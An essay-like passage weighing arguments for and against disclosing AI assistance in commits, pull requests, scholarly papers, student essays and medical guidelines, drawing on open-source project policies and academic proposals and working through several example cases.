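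Undisclosed AI help can also earn people credit they don't deserve. *I pledge to be transparent about the use of AI*, a forum post, calls unacknowledged AI writing "uncomfortably close to plagiarism". Shawn Rutledge, another Qt developer, compared naming an agent with naming a colleague who had done much of the work. Unlike a colleague, a model isn't harmed when someone else takes credit for its work, but that person's competitors are. Earp, Schuklenk and colleagues (2026), in *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship*, point out that it is demoralising to watch others win jobs and promotions with papers they barely contributed to. Honest credit therefore matters a great deal in a university, but less for an unpaid bug fix, unless Ines later cites the fix in a job application.

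Finally, voluntary disclosure may discourage honesty. *AI Disclosure Without Protection* argues that rational authors learn to under-report their AI use because disclosing it often makes people trust them less. A compulsory rule would remove honest authors' disadvantage if everyone obeyed it, but if only a quarter did, that quarter would bear the whole loss of trust. The paper therefore concentrates on reviewers. It proposes an explicit promise not to penalise disclosure, guidance on interpreting it, different treatment for different uses of AI, and a way for authors to complain.

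### The case for the user's choice

Many programmers begin with who is responsible for the code. Cockayne (2026), in *AI attribution belongs in the docs, not the commit*, tells his coding agent not to credit itself in commits, because the person who approves a change owns it entirely. The Apache Software Foundation's *"Authored by" and "Co-authored" tags* likewise treats a person who selects, edits and reviews AI-generated code as its author. On this view, a programmer who answers for a patch should decide how to describe it. But owning a patch doesn't entitle her to have it accepted. Even its sole author can owe reviewers an explanation of how she made it, just as a scientist who runs an experiment alone still has to describe the equipment.

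People don't report most of their other tools either. The Qt developer who objected to disclaimers had no interest in reading which editor or operating system a contributor had used. In *Aknowledging the use of AI in pull requests, and general AI policy*, an XWiki developer pointed out that programmers take ideas from colleagues, chats and books without listing them. In *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues (2025) expect AI writing tools to become like word processors, or the post office in a study that collects samples, which researchers depend on without acknowledging.

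But Rutledge rejected the comparison with editors, because developers usually say so when a program generates code from, for example, a protocol specification. *docs/process*, a proposed rule for Xen (a system that runs several operating systems on one machine), asks contributors to name AI tools but not compilers or editors. Naming specialised deterministic tools is optional. A deterministic tool gives the same output for the same input, so a reviewer can check the input and repeat the step, whereas an agent may write a different patch each time Ines asks. This is a good reason to report an agent that wrote most of a patch, but little reason to report one that completed a variable name.

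Schuklenk (2026), who has edited the journal *Bioethics* for 25 years, argues in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* that a paper's origin is irrelevant if someone takes responsibility for it. He wants every paper to have a guarantor, an identifiable person who vouches for its claims and sources and accepts the professional consequences if they are false. He says that journals exist to judge arguments and evidence, and that many already hide authors' identities from reviewers because identity has no bearing on a paper's merits.

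A guarantor has a reason to check the work, but the penalty comes only after someone finds a mistake. Schuklenk himself reports that some people send his journal two or three articles a week, and probably no one could vouch for that many carefully. The threat of a penalty is even weaker in open source, where a contributor can use a pseudonym and may have little to lose except an account.

Some people object only to marks that name the vendor. When the developer hughsie asked on social media how to credit an AI code reviewer in a commit, another developer, ebassi, replied that such trailers are free advertising in a place that nobody can change later. The simplest answer is to leave out the vendor's name, as Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, did with "Assisted-by: LLM". Fedora, a version of Linux, lets contributors choose whether to name the tool. *Bad example?*, a discussion of Fedora's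 policy, includes as one reason for allowing a generic label that the project had no use for the details. Against this, PeskyPotato quotes the blogger Xe Iaso, who thinks that tool names would show over time which tools cause the most trouble. That benefit justifies the advertising only if somebody keeps track of the problems each tool causes.

Marks can also reveal how someone works. A developer in the exchange with hughsie warned that employees who disclose AI use lower their own value and may lose their jobs to the same AI. *AI-Assisted Writing Disclosure Requirements in Academic Publishing* argues for authors' right to privacy in their choice of tools.

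The risk of disclosure grows with the amount of detail. Earp and colleagues cite a study of people who shared chatbot accounts, based on 245 survey responses and 36 interviews. Some participants avoided speculative topics, deleted chats or opened separate accounts because others might see what they typed. Researchers who expected reviewers to read their prompts might similarly avoid asking basic questions. A one-sentence disclosure doesn't reveal prompts, but a trailer on every commit reveals more than that sentence does, since an employer could add up a year of trailers.

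Deciding which uses of AI must be disclosed is also a problem. *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure* (2025), which drew on interviews with journal editors, concluded that "When in doubt, disclose" sounds simple, but that authors face unclear limits on when to disclose and how much to say. A July 2026 consultation by the International Science Council (2026) on a global research standard still listed the threshold as an open question. But a rule without an exact threshold can still be clear in obvious cases. For example, a requirement to disclose "substantial" AI use would cover an agent that wrote 200 lines.

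If nobody can enforce a disclosure rule, even a clear one may burden only honest people. They spend time complying and may be trusted less for disclosing, while others ignore the rule without penalty. Hosseini and colleagues call such rules superfluous. Yet journals have long had rules they can't fully check, including the requirement to disclose conflicts of interest such as payments from a drug company. Earp and colleagues accept that comparison. Conflict-of-interest statements set a professional expectation and create a public record, though they don't prevent lying. They deter people only if some lies are discovered and punished.

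Disclosure may also harm some groups more than others. Earp and colleagues name four groups that may gain most from AI help with writing: people working in a second language, people with conditions such as dyslexia, people with heavy caring responsibilities and researchers at poorly funded institutions. In *AI disclosure maybe it's nunya*, kellywebbdavies adds that readers tend to spot AI in the work of writers who lack the skill to edit out its traces or the money for the best models, while more privileged users escape notice.

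A journal could protect authors who disclose AI use by hiding the disclosure from reviewers until they have made their decision, but reviewers then couldn't use it to choose what to check more closely. Open-source projects would find this harder, because the maintainer who reads the disclosure is often the person who decides whether to accept the code.

### The dispute over help with writing

Some of the leading critics of compulsory disclosure used to support it. In 2023 Hosseini, Resnik and Holmes asked authors to describe their prompts, note which passages AI had affected and submit the relevant chats with the paper. Kaebnick and colleagues, a group of journal editors, also supported compulsory disclosure that year.

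By March 2025 two of these researchers had narrowed the demand. In *Disclosing Artificial Intelligence Use in Scientific Research and Publication*, Resnik and Hosseini (2025) would require disclosure only if AI use was intentional and substantial. They count a use as substantial if AI makes decisions that directly affect the results, or generates or analyses content, data or images. Under this test, Ines would have to disclose that an agent drafted her paper, but could choose whether to mention one that corrected her grammar.

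Hosseini, Gordijn, Kaebnick and Holmes made the full case for that choice in June 2025. Their proposal covers only "writing assistance", meaning the use of AI to improve the grammar, style or readability of existing text. They answer three common reasons for requiring disclosure:

- **Credit:** AI's help with wording is becoming too ordinary to need acknowledgement.
- **Evaluation:** readers could use a disclosure to judge particular claims only if it identified the affected passages, and most authors would write a general statement instead.
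- **Compliance:** editors don't need to know about writing assistance, because no journal bans it.

The third answer may not be quite right, since He and Bu counted 27 leading journals that banned AI in January 2025. Hosseini and colleagues propose optional checkboxes instead of a compulsory statement. The checkboxes would become visible only after publication, so they couldn't prejudice editors or reviewers.

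This proposal depends on authors being able to separate editing from drafting. Hosseini and colleagues think authors can, because a model delivers what the user requests. But they cite a peer reviewer's counterexample in a footnote. An author asks a model to shorten a sentence about male and female participants, and it returns one about "genders", which changes the claim. A general disclosure wouldn't help anyone find that sentence, so the example is a better argument for checking the text than for disclosing AI use.

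Hosseini and colleagues' argument about enforcement applies too broadly. If journals should drop a rule because they can't detect violations, they should also stop asking about whole sections drafted by AI, which a careful author can hide almost as easily. Hosseini and colleagues also took Springer's exemption for AI copy-editing as a sign that publishers expected such rules to fail, but Springer Nature has since removed the exemption.

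Bor Luen Tang, a biochemist, takes the opposite position in *Undeclared AI-Assisted Academic Writing as a Form of Research Misconduct* (2025), arguing that authors should declare any use of AI. Tang wants those who say they used it only for polishing to supply their prompts and original draft. Tang also argues that undeclared use can amount to falsification, which the US Office of Research Integrity counts as misconduct.

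That argument is persuasive when an author writes "polishing only" about a paper that AI drafted, because the statement is false. It is much less persuasive when an author doesn't mention a few corrected sentences. The definition Tang quotes covers manipulation, changes and omissions that leave research inaccurately represented, and minor language corrections don't have that effect.

*Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* suggests a compromise in which authors would tell editors about every use of AI, but tell readers only as much as the risk to the science justified. This would spare readers a lot of pointless statements, but it would also give editors the information that Hosseini and colleagues fear will bias them.

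Earp and colleagues proposed another compromise in October 2026. They reject a general duty to submit prompts, but want a declaration in every manuscript. Authors would state that they used no generative AI, used it only for copy-editing, or used it substantively, in which case they would describe how. They would include prompts where readers need them to assess the results, for example when a model analysed data. Earp and colleagues cite a survey of 20 bioethics journals in which only 12 of more than 1,000 papers from 2024 mentioned using or not using AI. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing from a missing statement. If every author had to make a declaration, readers could learn who had not used AI, at least among honest authors.

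Schuklenk co-wrote this proposal with three others, although he had argued in July that a manuscript's origin doesn't matter. The two positions are compatible if editors ask every author the question but don't investigate the answers.

### Commit, pull request or documentation

Programmers who accept disclosure still disagree about where to put it. PeskyPotato, replying to Akseli Lahtinen's criticism of advertising in commits, wants it in the commit, and expects agents to overrun any human contribution to a project whose history shows excessive AI use. Akseli (2026), in *Commit sigining and message policy*, accepts a mention in the merge request but not in the commit message. Ebassi also prefers the pull request, since disclosure is meant to help maintainers review a contribution. On that view, maintainers no longer need it once they merge the code.

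Cockayne prefers to disclose AI's part in the documentation rather than in commits. He compares a commit to a signature on a contract, which shows who answers for the work, and compares documentation to film credits, which show who contributed. One of his programs uses a model to write reference pages and lists the model as an author after the humans. He also labels automated replies to people who report bugs, because nobody on his side has taken charge of the conversation at that stage and it would be dishonest to let them think otherwise.

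Commits already contain credits, such as Co-authored-by trailers, as well as signatures, which weakens the comparison. Naming the model on a reference page also doesn't show readers who wrote the code that the page describes. sedited (2026), in *doc*, a proposal for the Bitcoin Core software, gives a better reason to keep agents out of the co-author line, which is that co-authors should be capable of fully understanding the commit. That rules out Co-authored-by for an agent but not Assisted-by.

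Disclosures can also go in Git notes, which Spinellis (2026) suggests in *Documenting AI-generated code commits* to keep visible commit messages short. These notes suit a team's own records better than a public project's disclosures, because copies of the code usually lack them.

### Silence, denial and conditions

Keeping quiet about AI is different from lying about it. Suppose Ines sends her patch to a project with no AI policy and doesn't mention the agent. The maintainers may wrongly assume that she wrote every line, but she hasn't said so. If one of them asks and she denies using AI, she gives them a false reason to trust the patch and prevents them from deciding for themselves. She could also decline to answer, which is honest and leaves them free to reject the patch. *I pledge to be transparent about the use of AI* relies on this difference in its approach to suspected AI users, which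 is to ask them politely and never accuse them in public.

A project or journal can prevent silence about AI use by asking everyone about it. If it offers the three choices that Earp and colleagues propose, an author who used AI heavily must either disclose it or give a false answer. A determined liar can still lie, but nobody can claim afterwards that they weren't asked. Even when nobody asks, silence can mislead if the setting implies an answer, as with a personal letter of condolence, which suggests that the sender chose the words.

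Ines may describe the patch however she likes on her own computer, but when she offers it to a project, she is asking other people to review it and maintain it for years, and they can reasonably set conditions. If she dislikes the conditions, she can keep the patch in her own copy of the program, which open-source licences allow.

A disclosure requirement is harder to justify when a user would lose a degree or a job by refusing, because she has no realistic alternative. The organisation should then state clearly how much AI use must be disclosed and promise not to punish honest answers. In every setting, it should demand only information it has a use for.

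### Four cases

Ines has an agent write 30 lines of code that rename the photographs on her computer. Nobody else will run the script, so her silence can't mislead anyone, and nobody is in a position to require disclosure. She should be free to turn off every mark of the agent's involvement. If she tells a friend that she wrote the script unaided, she is lying, but that hardly calls for a rule. She might still want a note for herself. Ebassi thought that people know what they did in their own projects, but conceded that someone might need to find AI-assisted code five years later. If she publishes the script, she has stronger reasons to disclose, because other people will start to rely on it.

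If the volunteer project requires disclosure, Ines should comply or not submit her patch. If it has no rule, she may stay silent, but the agent wrote most of the 200 lines, so a sentence saying so would be considerate and would take her only a minute. She shouldn't deny the agent's part if a maintainer asks. The maintainers can reasonably ask what the agent did and how she tested the result, because the answers affect their review. They have a weaker claim to see all her prompts or to know that she once asked a chatbot what a function did. A project that automatically closes any submission mentioning AI can't fairly complain that contributors don't volunteer that they used it, although it can still expect a truthful answer to a direct question.

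A teacher marks an essay to find out what the student can do, so taking responsibility for the text doesn't replace disclosing AI's part in it. A student who checks every sentence of an AI-written essay and accepts the blame for any errors still hasn't shown that they could have written it. Handing in an essay normally implies that the student did the work, so not disclosing AI drafting misleads the teacher even if nobody asks. Spell-checking is different because it rarely affects what the teacher is assessing.

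Compulsory disclosure is justified for substantial help, but students can't submit their essay elsewhere if they think the rule is unfair. According to Times Higher Education, students fear that teachers will judge or penalise them for declaring AI use accurately. A school should say in advance which uses it allows and not mark students down for declaring them. Students who use AI because of a disability should be able to tell the school privately.

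Suppose a panel of doctors uses an agent to find and summarise clinical trials, then publishes a guideline recommending a dose of a drug. Even if every member read the guideline carefully and accepted responsibility for it, nothing in the text would show that the agent had missed a trial. Doctors who know that an agent did the search can ask how the panel checked it, or repeat the search themselves.

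This use meets Resnik and Hosseini's test, because the agent analysed content and its choice of trials directly affected the result. The panel published the guideline for other people to act on, and patients had no chance to set conditions, so the panel can't object that the guideline is its own work. The panel should have to describe the agent's part in the methods section and explain how it verified the results, but it needn't mention help with grammar. The EU's labelling duty wouldn't guarantee this disclosure, because it exempts text that has had proper human review and has someone responsible for publishing it. The journal or medical body that publishes the guideline would have to require disclosure.
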